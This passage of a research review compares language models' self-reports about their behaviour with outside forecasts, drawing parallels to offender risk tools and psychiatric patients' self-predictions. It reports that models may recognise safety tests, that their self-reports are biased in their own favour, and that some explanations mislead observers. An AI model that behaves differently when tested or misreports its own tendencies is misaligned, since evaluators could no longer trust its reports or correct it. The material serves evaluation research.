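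Blandfort and Pawar tested that distinction by repeating Binder and colleagues' training. The training raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations only went from .18 to .19. The results were much the same for three other model families. Both studies can therefore be right, because a model can learn to predict its next answer without learning how it tends to behave.

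They suggest this may be because the computation that processes the prompt already begins to form the model's next answer, so training only has to connect that information to the report. No single computation contains a rate across hundreds of conversations. The model could learn the rate from examples and store it as a fact, but it can't get it from processing the prompt. They haven't tested this explanation by examining the models' internals.

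### How secure the negative result is

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 expectations before the final test. Nine held, one held in part and three failed. One of the failures concerned self-knowledge. In the tuning data, the self-advantage was concentrated in exam accuracy (.17) and the forbidden-tool test (.21), but in the final test it fell to .03 and −.11 respectively, so the apparent self-knowledge was probably due to chance.

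The models' predictions had a split-half reliability of .8 to .95, so inconsistent answers don't explain the weak correlations. The behavioural data are a more serious limit. Each correlation for a single model on a single evaluation is based on 7 to 33 conditions and is very imprecise, so only the averages deserve much weight. The researchers also had to leave out nine combinations of model and evaluation because the behaviour never occurred in the test data, which removed some of the safest models from the most safety-relevant tests.

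Those zeros could mean that the models behave well, or that they recognised a test. If they recognised it, the measured rate doesn't reliably indicate how they would behave in deployment, and the study can't show whether their self-reports would have predicted that behaviour. All nine evaluations are built from public sources. A model that had seen them in training should have found its own behaviour easier to predict, which strengthens the evidence that the models predict themselves poorly.

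### Explanations that help an observer

The best evidence in favour of self-reports comes from asking models to explain a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict a model's answer to a similar case. It studied 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer, also a language model, then predicted the first model's judgement of a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs of cases, covering health, business, income and moral dilemmas.

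The researchers measured how much the explanation improved the observer's accuracy, as a share of the possible improvement. The formula is (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is accuracy with the explanation and b is accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, the improvement is 7 of a possible 30 points, or about 23%. This share was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11% to 37%.

A model's explanation could help predict its behaviour without containing any self-knowledge, since another model might give the same sensible reasons. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table covers the top three models in each family.

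| Model family | Improvement from its own explanations | Improvement from other models' explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, observers predicted a model's behaviour better with its own explanations than with another model's, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference includes zero. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The main reported gains imply that observers were wrong about 30% of the time without an explanation. At that rate, a model's own explanations would lead to roughly one more correct prediction in every 100 than another model's would.

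Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before answering, which an explanation can summarise. The Gemma models don't write any and had the smallest advantage, but they still had one. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge. The result favours that view over a purely generic account, but the effect is small, and the self-knowledge concerns a decision the model has just made or is about to make.

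Explanations can also mislead, and about 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where they provided 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. An evaluator studying a model's values would therefore be relying on its explanations where they help least. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes human participants who were also misled, abandoning a correct prediction after reading a persuasive explanation that didn't address what had changed in the new question.

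### Noticing an internal state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey tested a model's self-knowledge by altering its internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity associated with a word such as "bread", added that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't get the answer by reading.

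Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best setting. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and injecting concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model normally called the word an accident, but it said the word was intended if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread beforehand.

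These results show that some reports depend on the model's internal state. Lindsey emphasises that the ability is unreliable and that the model may have invented everything in its reports except the detection and the name.

Researchers also disagree about what the model detects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. They used open-weight models because they had no access to the internals of the Claude models Lindsey tested. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they also reported an injected thought when only the prompt had been manipulated. When they could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they still couldn't tell the two manipulations apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be noticing only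 that something is unusual. The Claude models might do better on this test.

Even if a model could detect injected concepts perfectly, that wouldn't show it can predict its own behaviour. An injected concept is present while the model is answering, whereas a tendency to give in to users is a pattern across conversations that haven't happened yet. Similarly, someone can notice that they are angry and still have little idea how often they lose their temper in a year.

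Access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily help an outsider predict its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. Three tools for reading the other model's internal activity gave Opus no advantage over reading the transcript. The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature being edited and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

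### How people compare

Psychologists have compared people's predictions about themselves with their predictions about others. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower in an upcoming charity drive. The students guessed that 56% of their peers would buy one, and 83% expected to buy one themselves, but only 43% did. Further experiments suggested that the guesses about others were closer because people used base rates when predicting others but largely ignored them when predicting themselves.

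Models' self-reports are biased in their own favour, as people's are. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about peers, but better at distinguishing who would act from who wouldn't. Blandfort and Pawar found the bias in models but hardly any of that benefit, although they compared situations within a model rather than individuals.

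People judge some of their own traits better than their friends do, and others worse. Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) compared 165 people's self-ratings, and ratings from their friends and from strangers, with behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, where self-regard biases self-ratings. For traits such as talkativeness, all three groups were about equally accurate. If models resemble people in this respect, outside measurement is most valuable for traits that developers reward, such as honesty and caution.

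## Offenders' self-reports compared with actuarial tools

Courts, prisons and parole boards have to predict how people will behave, and those people often gain from describing themselves favourably. Researchers have therefore spent decades comparing offenders' self-reports with outside forecasts, many from actuarial tools. An actuarial tool specifies which items to consider and exactly how to combine them into a score, as Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2004) explain in *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism*.

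### How a tool turns facts into a score

Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey published the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) in 1993. They had studied the files of 618 men who had passed through a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. About 31% of the men committed another violent offence within about seven years of their release. The researchers looked for facts in the files that distinguished those who reoffended violently from the rest, and kept 12 of them as the guide's items.

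The researchers based the points for each item on how often men with that characteristic reoffended, adding or subtracting roughly one point for every 5 percentage points above or below the overall rate. If 46% of men with a characteristic reoffended, for example, it would add 3 points. A man who didn't live with both parents until he was 16 gets 3 points, and one who did loses 2. Failing on an earlier conditional release adds 3. Being under 27 at the time of the offence adds 2, while being 39 or over subtracts 5. The most points, 12, are for a very high score on the Psychopathy Checklist, on which a clinician rates traits such as callousness and impulsiveness.

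Some of the weights are surprising. A man's score drops by 3 points if he has schizophrenia and by 2 if he killed his victim, because such men reoffended less often than others in this sample. The tool can be used without explaining these patterns, and the person scoring it can't change a weight that looks wrong.

The total places the man in one of nine bands:

| Total score | Men in the original sample | Share who violently reoffended |
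|---|---|---|
| −22 or lower | 11 | 0% |
| −21 to −15 | 71 | 8% |
| −14 to −8 | 101 | 12% |
| −7 to −1 | 111 | 17% |
| 0 to 6 | 116 | 35% |
| 7 to 13 | 96 | 44% |
| 14 to 20 | 74 | 55% |
| 21 to 27 | 29 | 76% |
| 28 or higher | 9 | 100% |

A man with 10 points belongs to a band in which 44% of 96 other men reoffended, but his score doesn't show whether he is more like those who reoffended or those who didn't. The rates of 0% and 100% come from only 11 and 9 men respectively, so they don't make it certain whether a man in either band will reoffend.

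These figures give an AUC of about .76, which corresponds to a correlation of about .38 if 22% of people reoffend. However, a tool usually fits its original sample better than it fits other people, because some of the patterns in any sample are due to chance. Campbell, French and Gendreau (2007), in *Assessing the Utility of Risk Assessment Tools and Personality Measures*, reviewed 88 studies of violence by offenders, in which the base rate for violence after release was also about 22%. They found that the VRAG's average correlation with violent reoffending was .32.

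The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) uses simpler arithmetic, with every item counting equally. An assessor rates 54 items in ten areas, including criminal history, work and education, companions, alcohol and drugs, and attitudes, then uses the manual to convert the total into a percentile and a risk category. The developers chose the items from a theory of why people offend, so a high score in an area also suggests a problem that treatment could address.

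### How accurate the tools are

The Level of Service family, which includes the LSI-R, is the most widely used group of actuarial tools. In *Thirty Years of Research on the Level of Service Scales*, Olver, Stockdale and Wormith (2013) cite a count of more than a million assessments in 2010. They combined 128 studies of 137,931 offenders, of whom about 36% reoffended during an average follow-up of just over two years. Total scores correlated .30 with reoffending. At that base rate, a randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 68% of the time.

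Criminal history, education and employment, substance abuse, and companions were among the best predictors of reoffending. Emotional problems and money troubles were the weakest.

The scales were most accurate in Canada, where they originated, and least accurate in the United States. Their correlations were also lower for ethnic minorities (.23) than for other offenders (.32). A tool's average accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will work in a particular prison. Wormith receives royalties from one of the scales, but the large differences between studies are a more serious reason for caution.

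### Why fixed rules tend to beat unaided judgement

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and a statistical rule had predicted the same outcomes. The rule did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, covering medicine as well as psychology. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in a third to a half of the studies, while the experts clearly won in 6–16%.

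One reason is that a rule gives the same score whenever it receives the same facts, while a clinician's opinion can vary with mood or with the previous case. A rule like the VRAG's also takes its weights from what happened to hundreds of people. Clinicians seldom learn what became of the people they assessed, so they have little chance to correct their mistakes.

Clinicians can also give weight to facts that sound important but don't predict the outcome. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon list several that assessors of sexual offenders commonly considered, including the seriousness of the offence, low self-esteem and denial of the crime. An earlier review had found that none of them was related to sexual reoffending. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon reviewed 95 studies and found that actuarial tools were consistently more accurate than unguided clinical opinion.

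In Campbell and colleagues' review, clinicians' unstructured judgements had an average correlation of .18 with violent reoffending, not far below some of the tools. But that average came from only four studies, which barely described how the clinicians had reached their conclusions.

Clinicians' judgements are much better when they first have to consider a fixed list of relevant factors. This approach is called structured professional judgement, and its best-known instrument is the HCR-20, which covers a person's history, current mental state and future circumstances. Chevalier (2017) compared clinicians' final ratings on such instruments with the totals from adding up the items. The AUCs were almost identical, at .701 for the ratings and .698 for the totals, but the ratings still added some information to the totals.

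Campbell and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers made four new tools by mixing items at random from four established ones, including the VRAG and the LSI-R. The new tools predicted reoffending as well as the originals, so the precise formula may matter less than looking at the right facts.

### Tools and questionnaires on the same offenders

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of assessment is to give both to the same people and then record what they do. *Risk-Appraisal Versus Self-Report in the Prediction of Criminal Justice Outcomes* (Walters, 2006) combined 22 such studies, which provided 27 pairs of results. Each pair compared at least one of five risk-appraisal instruments (the VRAG, the Level of Service Inventory, the Psychopathy Checklist, the HCR-20 and the Lifestyle Criminality Screening Form) with questionnaires that offenders filled in themselves. Some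 questionnaires covered personality or mental health in general, while others asked about criminal attitudes and habits.

Actuarial tools were modestly better than self-report questionnaires at predicting reoffending, but the two were about equally good at predicting conduct in prison. For violent reoffending, Campbell and colleagues report that the average correlations in Walters's review were .24 for the actuarial tools and .17 for the questionnaires. If 22% of people reoffended, these would correspond to AUCs of about .66 and .62. Given 100 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the actuarial tools would rank the reoffender as higher risk in about four more pairs than the questionnaires would. That estimate is imprecise because it comes from only nine effect sizes.

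The actuarial tools' advantage over self-report questionnaires disappeared when Walters considered only questionnaires about matters relevant to crime. A measure of hopelessness or general anger may describe someone accurately without indicating whether they will break the law. Much of the questionnaires' apparent weakness therefore came from asking about matters with little relevance to crime. Broad trait questions are poor predictors of specific acts for a similar reason.

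Walters also used 72 comparisons between an instrument and a questionnaire to test whether each method added information to the other. Both did on average, so an evaluator who already had a score from one could still learn something from the other.

Walters had a stake in both methods compared in his review, because he had developed one of the questionnaires, on criminal thinking, and had helped develop the Lifestyle Criminality Screening Form. He expected the methods to perform equally well, but the overall result for reoffending contradicted this.

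Critics of self-report argued that offenders lie, that some can't read well enough, and that many lack insight into themselves. Walters replied that if questionnaires predict as well as the alternatives, it doesn't matter whether offenders have insight. That is right for a parole board, but it also means that a good correlation is no evidence that offenders understand themselves. The same is true of a language model whose answers correlate with its behaviour.

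### The Self-Appraisal Questionnaire

The questionnaire with the best results is the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ), by the Canadian psychologist Wagdy Loza. According to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ)*, a US government profile, it has 72 items and takes about 15 minutes, with no interview. Six scales contribute to the prediction:

- criminal tendencies
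- antisocial personality problems
- conduct problems
- criminal history
- alcohol and drug abuse
- antisocial associates.

A seventh scale measures anger, and an eighth checks whether the answers are believable. Offenders could fake their answers, although Mills, Loza and Kroner (2003) argue in *Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability* that offenders' self-reports are robust to faking.

Loza, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2000), in *Reliability, Construct, and Concurrent Validities of the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire*, tested an early 67-item version of the questionnaire (SAQ) on 303 men in Canadian federal custody. In 2001, Daryl Kroner and Loza compared the SAQ with the VRAG, the Psychopathy Checklist and a 15-item Canadian actuarial tool. They assessed 78 prisoners with all four and later checked a national police database for new offences. The SAQ's accuracy was statistically equivalent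 to that of the other three for both violent and nonviolent reoffending.

A sample of 78 is too small to show that the measures are equally good. The margin of error on a single correlation is about .2 in either direction, so a questionnaire that was considerably worse than the VRAG could have done as well in this sample.

A later study followed 91 men for five years after release and added the LSI-R to the comparison. For both violent and general reoffending, the SAQ had the highest or second-highest correlation of the five measures. On two of the established tools, the VRAG and the LSI-R, men in the medium-risk group reoffended more often and sooner than those in the high-risk group. The small sample probably explains this reversal, and is also a reason not to read much into the SAQ's high ranking.

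Loza, who developed the SAQ, took part in much of this research. *A nine-year follow-up study* (MacTavish, Loza and Loza-Fanous, 2007) tested the SAQ over a longer period. *Cross-Validation of the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire with a Maximum-Security Psychiatric Population* (Villeneuve, Oliver and Loza, 2003) found that it also predicted satisfactorily for high-risk psychiatric prisoners. Developers often know best how to use their own instrument, so good results from them needn't indicate bias. But a prison can't expect the same accuracy until other researchers get similar results.

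The Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ) did not predict reoffending in its first independent test, which used a sample of 159 drug-dealing offenders. After published criticism of that work, Mitchell, Caudy and MacKenzie (2013) retested the SAQ in *A reanalysis of the self-appraisal questionnaire*, using a larger sample, a much longer follow-up and a different measure of reoffending. The total score modestly predicted reconviction, but three of the six prediction scales were still insufficiently reliable, and four measured more than one characteristic each. The total may therefore be a useful summary of many risk factors even though the individual scales are poor measures of what their names suggest.

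*The predictive and incremental validity of two self-report risk assessment measures* (Rodrigues, Seto and colleagues, 2016) tested whether the SAQ adds to the predictions of an established tool. The researchers assessed 121 male offenders with mental health problems using the Ontario version of the Level of Service Inventory, the SAQ, and a separate questionnaire about criminal attitudes and associates. All three predicted reoffending within a year. Adding the SAQ to the Level of Service score didn't improve the prediction, but adding the attitudes questionnaire did.

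Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the SAQ added nothing because it measures much the same things as the tool. Loza co-wrote the paper, so the result is unlikely to come from hostility to the questionnaire. The result also clarifies Walters's finding that self-reports and actuarial tools complement each other. A questionnaire seems most useful when it asks about something the assessor doesn't already know, such as what an offender thinks about crime.

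### What the larger reviews found

Two reviews compared methods across many more studies. In a 2009 journal article, Campbell and colleagues reviewed research on violent reoffending. *What Works! A Meta-Analysis of General Risk Prediction Instruments* (French, 2021) covers reoffending in general, with 263 studies and more than a million people. French had also worked on the first review, so the second isn't fully independent. The table gives the average correlations by source of information.

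| Source of information | Violent reoffending (Campbell and colleagues) | General reoffending (French) |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | .26 | .31 |
| Files and interview | .30 | .25 |
| Files, interview and questionnaire | not reported | .29 |
| Questionnaire only | .12 | .24 |
| Interview only | .11 | too few results |

In the first review, professionals who only interviewed offenders predicted no better than a questionnaire, and both did much worse than methods that used files. The interviewers' training evidently couldn't make up for the lack of files. However, the methods also used different instruments, so the source of information may not explain the whole difference.

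Questionnaires did twice as well in French's review as in Campbell and colleagues' earlier one. Part of the reason may be that general reoffending is more common than violence and easier to predict. The mix of questionnaires probably matters too, since Campbell and colleagues' average of .12 included measures with little connection to crime. Across all methods, measures relevant to crime correlated .26 with violent reoffending, compared with .07 for irrelevant ones.

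The SAQ did far better than the average questionnaire in both reviews:

| Instrument | Violent reoffending (Campbell and colleagues) | General reoffending (French) |
|---|---|---|
| SAQ | .37 | .36 |
| VRAG | .32 | .32 |
| Level of Service Inventory | .28 | .30 |
| Psychopathy Checklist–Revised | .27 | .27 |
| HCR-20 | .22 | .23 |

These rankings are less informative than they look. The SAQ's figures come from only eight results in the first review and ten in the second, and both times the confidence intervals overlap with the VRAG's. The instruments were also tested on different offenders in different studies, whereas Walters compared methods on the same people. Campbell and colleagues considered the SAQ very promising but advised against using it alone. The evidence supports ranking a good questionnaire roughly level with the established tools, but not above them.

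### Self-report inside the tools

The comparison between tools and self-report is less clear-cut than these tables suggest, because many tools include self-report. An assessor scoring the LSI-R or the HCR-20 normally interviews the offender as well as reading the files. Tools that rely on files can also include information the offender once gave someone. The VRAG, for example, has an item on alcohol problems, and much of the information about drinking in a file may have come from the offender. The Level of Service family includes a version that offenders complete themselves.

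Unlike self-reports, actuarial tools let a trained person check the offender's account against other evidence. French describes how the sources fail in different ways. People completing a questionnaire may misunderstand it, lie or lose interest. An interviewer may be biased or deceived, and a file may be incomplete or inaccurate. Using several sources should let the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

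The reviews only partly support this. Adding files to an interview is associated with much better predictions, but adding an interview to files has no consistent benefit. It was associated with higher accuracy for violent reoffending in the first review and lower accuracy for general reoffending in the second. An interview may still be useful for planning treatment, which requires more than a risk score.

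Official records are seriously incomplete because they include only the offences that the authorities discover. French cites a British study in which people interviewed at intervals from the age of 14 to 48 reported 22 offences for every one on the official record. People will sometimes disclose far more than their records contain, though these participants faced no penalty for admitting their offences.

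In *Assessing the Validity of the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire*, Kubiak, Kim and colleagues (2014) similarly found that the SAQ scores of 543 imprisoned women were closely related to the violence they reported, as distinct from whether they had a violent conviction. The women may have been disclosing acts that never reached a court. But they supplied both the scores and the reports, so a general willingness to admit to bad behaviour would also produce a link.

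Offences missing from official records also affect how accurate any method appears. If someone says he is likely to steal again and then steals without being caught, most studies count his answer as a mistake. Tools that use criminal records may be less affected, because people the police have often caught before may be more likely to be caught again. Measuring reoffending by official reconviction would then slightly favour these tools over self-report.

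### Remembering is different from forecasting

The questionnaires that work best also don't ask offenders to forecast their own behaviour. Several of the SAQ's six prediction scales deal largely with the past, including criminal history, conduct problems, and alcohol and drug abuse. The questionnaire adds up the answers, much as an actuarial tool does, so its results can't show whether prisoners would be good at forecasting their own behaviour. Researchers have asked psychiatric patients for such forecasts.

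A single fact about an offender's past predicts reoffending only modestly. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon cite a correlation of .19 between previous and later sexual offences across 29 samples. In French's review, tools that used only fixed facts, such as age and previous offences, correlated .31 with reoffending, compared with .23 for tools that used only things that can change, such as attitudes and employment.

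The Self-Appraisal Questionnaire (SAQ) works partly as an actuarial tool for which the offender supplies the data, so its name is a little misleading. Its success shows that prisoners can report risk factors accurately enough for someone else to make a prediction from them.

### A model's test record and its word

A language model's closest equivalent to a criminal record is the record of its behaviour in earlier tests. Research on offenders suggests starting with the record and using self-report to fill its gaps, and the evidence from models suggests the same. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models predicted their own behaviour better when they saw their record from other tests, but Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of the same record than the models themselves did.

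The best predictor in that study was the average behaviour of other models in the same situation, which also involved the least judgement. Like a VRAG band, it predicts that a new case will resemble earlier ones.

The SAQ's success doesn't easily carry over to models. A prisoner remembers his past, including offences that no one else knows about, whereas a model usually has access to its past conversations only if a developer supplies the logs. Anyone with the logs could analyse them directly, so the model's account would add little beyond a summary.

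Questions about attitudes are a more promising parallel, since offenders' attitudes added some predictive value to an established tool in Rodrigues and colleagues' study. Models' general self-descriptions have so far been much less useful. Contreras compared 25 models and found almost no link on average between their self-descriptions and human ratings. His study is the closest in design to the offender studies because it ranks individual models by what they say about themselves. However, his questionnaire covered ordinary habits such as caution and wordiness, so it doesn't show how well models' stated attitudes to serious misconduct would predict that misconduct.

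Evaluators can put a model in the same situation thousands of times, which gives them one large advantage over parole boards. A prisoner is released once, and the study records only whether he reoffends. If a model misbehaves in 30% of 2,000 independent runs, the standard error is only about 1 percentage point. That 30% also describes the particular model, whereas the 44% in the VRAG's sixth band describes a group of men with similar scores.

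Forecasts from a record or a self-report are mainly useful for situations that are too expensive, dangerous or unusual to stage. For these situations, a model's record may be less informative than a prisoner's, because it covers conduct in tests, which the model may recognise as tests, whereas most of a criminal record covers conduct in ordinary life. Prisons have a milder version of this problem. In Campbell and colleagues' review, older tools that relied mostly on fixed facts were the best predictors of violence in prison, but newer tools that also included changeable problems were slightly better at predicting violence after release.

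Evaluators also have too few models to build a tool like the VRAG. Its developers studied 618 men, of whom about 190 reoffended. Studies of models often compare one or two dozen, several of which may come from the same developer and share much of their training. With so few cases, weights for 12 items would mostly reflect chance. An equally weighted checklist, more like the LSI-R, would be safer, and the experiment with randomly mixed items suggests it might lose little accuracy. Evaluators would still need an outcome for it to predict. If none of the models has yet done serious harm in deployment, nobody can calculate how often models with a given score do so.

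Finally, a model's record applies only to the version that produced it. The VRAG can use a man's childhood and previous convictions years later because they stay the same, but a model's behaviour can change with a small amount of further training, as it did in Vaugrante and colleagues' experiments. The previous version's record is still useful as an outside forecast for the new version, since the two share most of their training. A developer can replace that record by running the same tests on the new version before release, while the researchers who followed the SAQ's 91 men had to wait five years for their results.

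## Patients' predictions of their own violence and self-harm

The questionnaires that work best with offenders mostly collect facts about their past, and someone else uses the answers to make a prediction. A few psychiatric researchers have instead asked patients to predict their own violence or self-harm, which is much closer to asking a language model what it would do.

### One question about violence

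For *The Utility of Patients’ Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* (2013), Skeem, Manchak and colleagues interviewed 86 inpatients at a large psychiatric hospital. The patients were aged 18 to 40 and had both a mental disorder and a drug or alcohol problem, which put them at high risk of violence. The study excluded people with schizophrenia or current delusions.

The interviewer first talked with each patient about their living circumstances, relationships, temper and recent violent incidents. Near the end, the interviewer defined violence as any act that physically harms another person or is meant to. The patient then answered "how concerned should your therapist be that you might be violent" over the next two months, on a scale from 0 (no concern) to 5 (greatly concerned). The average answer was 1.4.

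The interviewers also completed two tools that take less than 15 minutes each. The Clinically Feasible Iterative Classification Tree (ICT-CF) sorts patients into 11 risk groups with branching questions. The Modified Screening Tool (MST) counts up to five risk factors, such as youth, past violence and anger.

Two months after discharge, the researchers found 63 of the patients, asked them about any violence since, and checked treatment records. Ten (16%) had been involved in serious violence, such as injuring someone or making a threat with a weapon in hand, and 23 (37%) in violence of any kind. For sensitivity and specificity in the table, a self-rating of 3 or more counts as a prediction of violence.

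| Predictor | AUC, any violence | AUC, serious violence | Sensitivity, serious violence | Specificity, serious violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own rating | .69 | .74 | 50% | 78% |
| MST | .58 | .66 | 30% | 85% |
| ICT-CF | .63 | .59 | 40% | 60% |

Adding the patients' self-ratings to the two tools also improved prediction a lot, raising a measure of explained variation for yes-or-no outcomes from about .02 to .21. Adding the tools to the self-ratings made no significant difference.

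Only ten patients were seriously violent, though, so the AUC of .74 has a margin of error of roughly ±.19. The difference between the self-rating and the weaker tool wasn't statistically significant (p = .13).

The choice of patients probably also put the tools at a disadvantage. Everyone in the study was fairly young, had a substance problem and had no active delusions. The MST uses all three factors, but a factor that everyone shares can't separate violent patients from the rest. The ICT-CF had an AUC of .80 in the more varied sample its developers used to build it. The patients' predictions could therefore distinguish between people with similar scores on the tools, but they might not predict violence better than the tools on an ordinary ward.

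The patients supplied most of the outcome data as well as the forecasts. Someone who hides a violent temper may deny the risk and later deny the violence, which would look like an accurate prediction. Skeem and colleagues reply that, in the most rigorous earlier research, friends and relatives revealed only 4% of violence that patients hadn't reported. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some violence has no witness who would tell a researcher.

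### Larger studies on acute wards

John Olav Roaldset and Stål Bjørkly asked people admitted to an acute psychiatric ward in Ålesund, Norway, for similar forecasts. The project covered all 489 people admitted in one year (Roaldset, Bjørkly and Gøtestam, 2009, *Patients’ Self-Report as Predictor of Self-Harm and Violence*). Patients rated their risk of violence and self-harm at admission and again at discharge, on a scale from no risk to very high risk. They could also answer "don't know" or decline.

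Roaldset and Bjørkly published the results in 2010, and Roaldset's thesis, *Risk assessment of violent, suicidal and self-injurious behaviour in acute psychiatry* (2010), summarises them. The analysis covered 429 patients during their stay and 266 after discharge. The patients' own ratings predicted violence, suicidal behaviour and self-injury on the ward and for three months afterwards, and still predicted violence after a year. The ratings were more accurate for self-harm during the stay and for violence after discharge. But Roaldset advises against relying on them alone and suggests combining them with established procedures.

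*Screening for risk of violence using service users' self-perceptions* (Lockertsen, Procter and colleagues, 2017) included all 512 people admitted to an acute ward at a Norwegian emergency hospital in one year. Nearly 80% said they posed no risk or a low risk of violence, and only seven rated their risk as moderate or high. The researchers grouped these seven with the patients who answered "don't know" or wouldn't answer. The odds of violence in this combined group were 4.65 times those of patients who reported no risk or a low risk.

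That result is mostly about people who didn't give a clear denial, since seven admissions are too few to analyse. Staff uncertainty may be informative too. *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* (Roaldset, Gustavsen and colleagues, 2023) cites a reanalysis of about 1,500 hospital admissions, in which a "don't know" from staff on a risk checklist indicated about as much risk as a "maybe". Researchers who discard such answers as missing data may lose some of their best evidence.

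Self-ratings have added less to good tools than they did in Skeem and colleagues' study. In *Predictive validity and gender differences in a biopsychosocial model*, Eriksen, Færden and colleagues (2018) added patients' self-ratings and two cholesterol measurements to the V-RISK-10, a ten-item checklist that staff fill in. Together, the additions improved prediction only slightly, and not significantly, both for 348 inpatients and for 101 patients followed for three months after discharge. The self-rating did make a significant contribution of its own after discharge, when staff could no longer watch the patients.

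*Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making* (van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues, 2015) studied outpatients in the Netherlands who were in treatment because of violent, sexual or other offences. The outpatients chose their main risk factors and strengths and rated how well they were doing on each. Case managers recorded a violent or criminal incident in 19% of the six-month periods that followed. The patients' ratings had AUCs of .62 for risk factors and .65 for strengths, compared with .62 for the case manager's estimate of violence risk. Combining all three raised the AUC to .70.

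Combining the two assessments probably improved prediction because patients and case managers knew different things. Patients chose only 28% of the key risk factors that their case managers chose for them. But in the randomised trial that included this study, using both assessments to plan treatment had no effect on the number of violent incidents.

There is still little research on patients' perceptions of their own violence risk. Roaldset, Gustavsen and colleagues found three articles, all with positive results. They then added the views of the young person or their parents to a new checklist for adolescents. The item was related to violence, but the checklist's AUC was almost the same with it (.783) as without it (.787). Only 11 of the 67 patients were violent, and Roaldset worked on all of these Norwegian studies of self-ratings, so more independent tests would be useful.

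### What staff can predict on the ward

Violence is common in psychiatric hospitals. *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital* (Fazel, Toynbee and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 122 studies in which an average of 32% of inpatients were violent. Staff can therefore quickly check whether a prediction of violence was right, and several tools predict violence well.

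The most accurate predictions of violence cover only the next day. For the Brøset Violence Checklist, staff score six items, including confusion, irritability and threats, from what they see on the ward. *Predicting inpatient violence using an extended version of the Brøset-Violence-Checklist* combined the checklist with a clinician's overall impression of the risk. The AUC for physical attacks was .95 in the 219 patients used to develop the measure and .89 in 300 new patients.

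Tools for longer periods tend to be less accurate. The V-RISK-10 had an AUC of .82 for violence during hospital stays in two Norwegian departments, according to Palo Alto University's *V-Risk-10 Screening Tool Shows Promising Results in Acute Psychiatric Ward*. Kös, Bräunig and Hausam (2024), in *The predictive validity of the V-RISK-10 and BVC among involuntarily admitted patients*, assessed 111 people with both the V-RISK-10 and the Brøset checklist. The Brøset checklist predicted events soon after admission better than the V-RISK-10 did, but the V-RISK-10 was better for later ones.

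Abidin, Davoren and colleagues (2013), in *Susceptibility (risk and protective) factors for in-patient violence and self-harm*, followed 98 patients in a secure hospital in Dublin for about six months. A structured judgement of protective factors, such as empathy and secure attachment in childhood, predicted who would avoid violence with an AUC of .85. Violent and non-violent patients no longer differed in their protective-factor scores after adjustment for scores on the HCR-20, the established structured judgement instrument.

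A patient's forecast with an AUC of .74 is thus respectable, but staff who know the patient and use a good checklist can often do better. Fazel and colleagues built a model from simple facts (age, sex, diagnosis and type of ward) that had an AUC of .75 for violent incidents. Adding ten changeable factors, such as recent anxiety and impulsivity, raised it only to .77. These figures come from different patients and periods, so they allow only a rough comparison of the methods.

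### Self-harm

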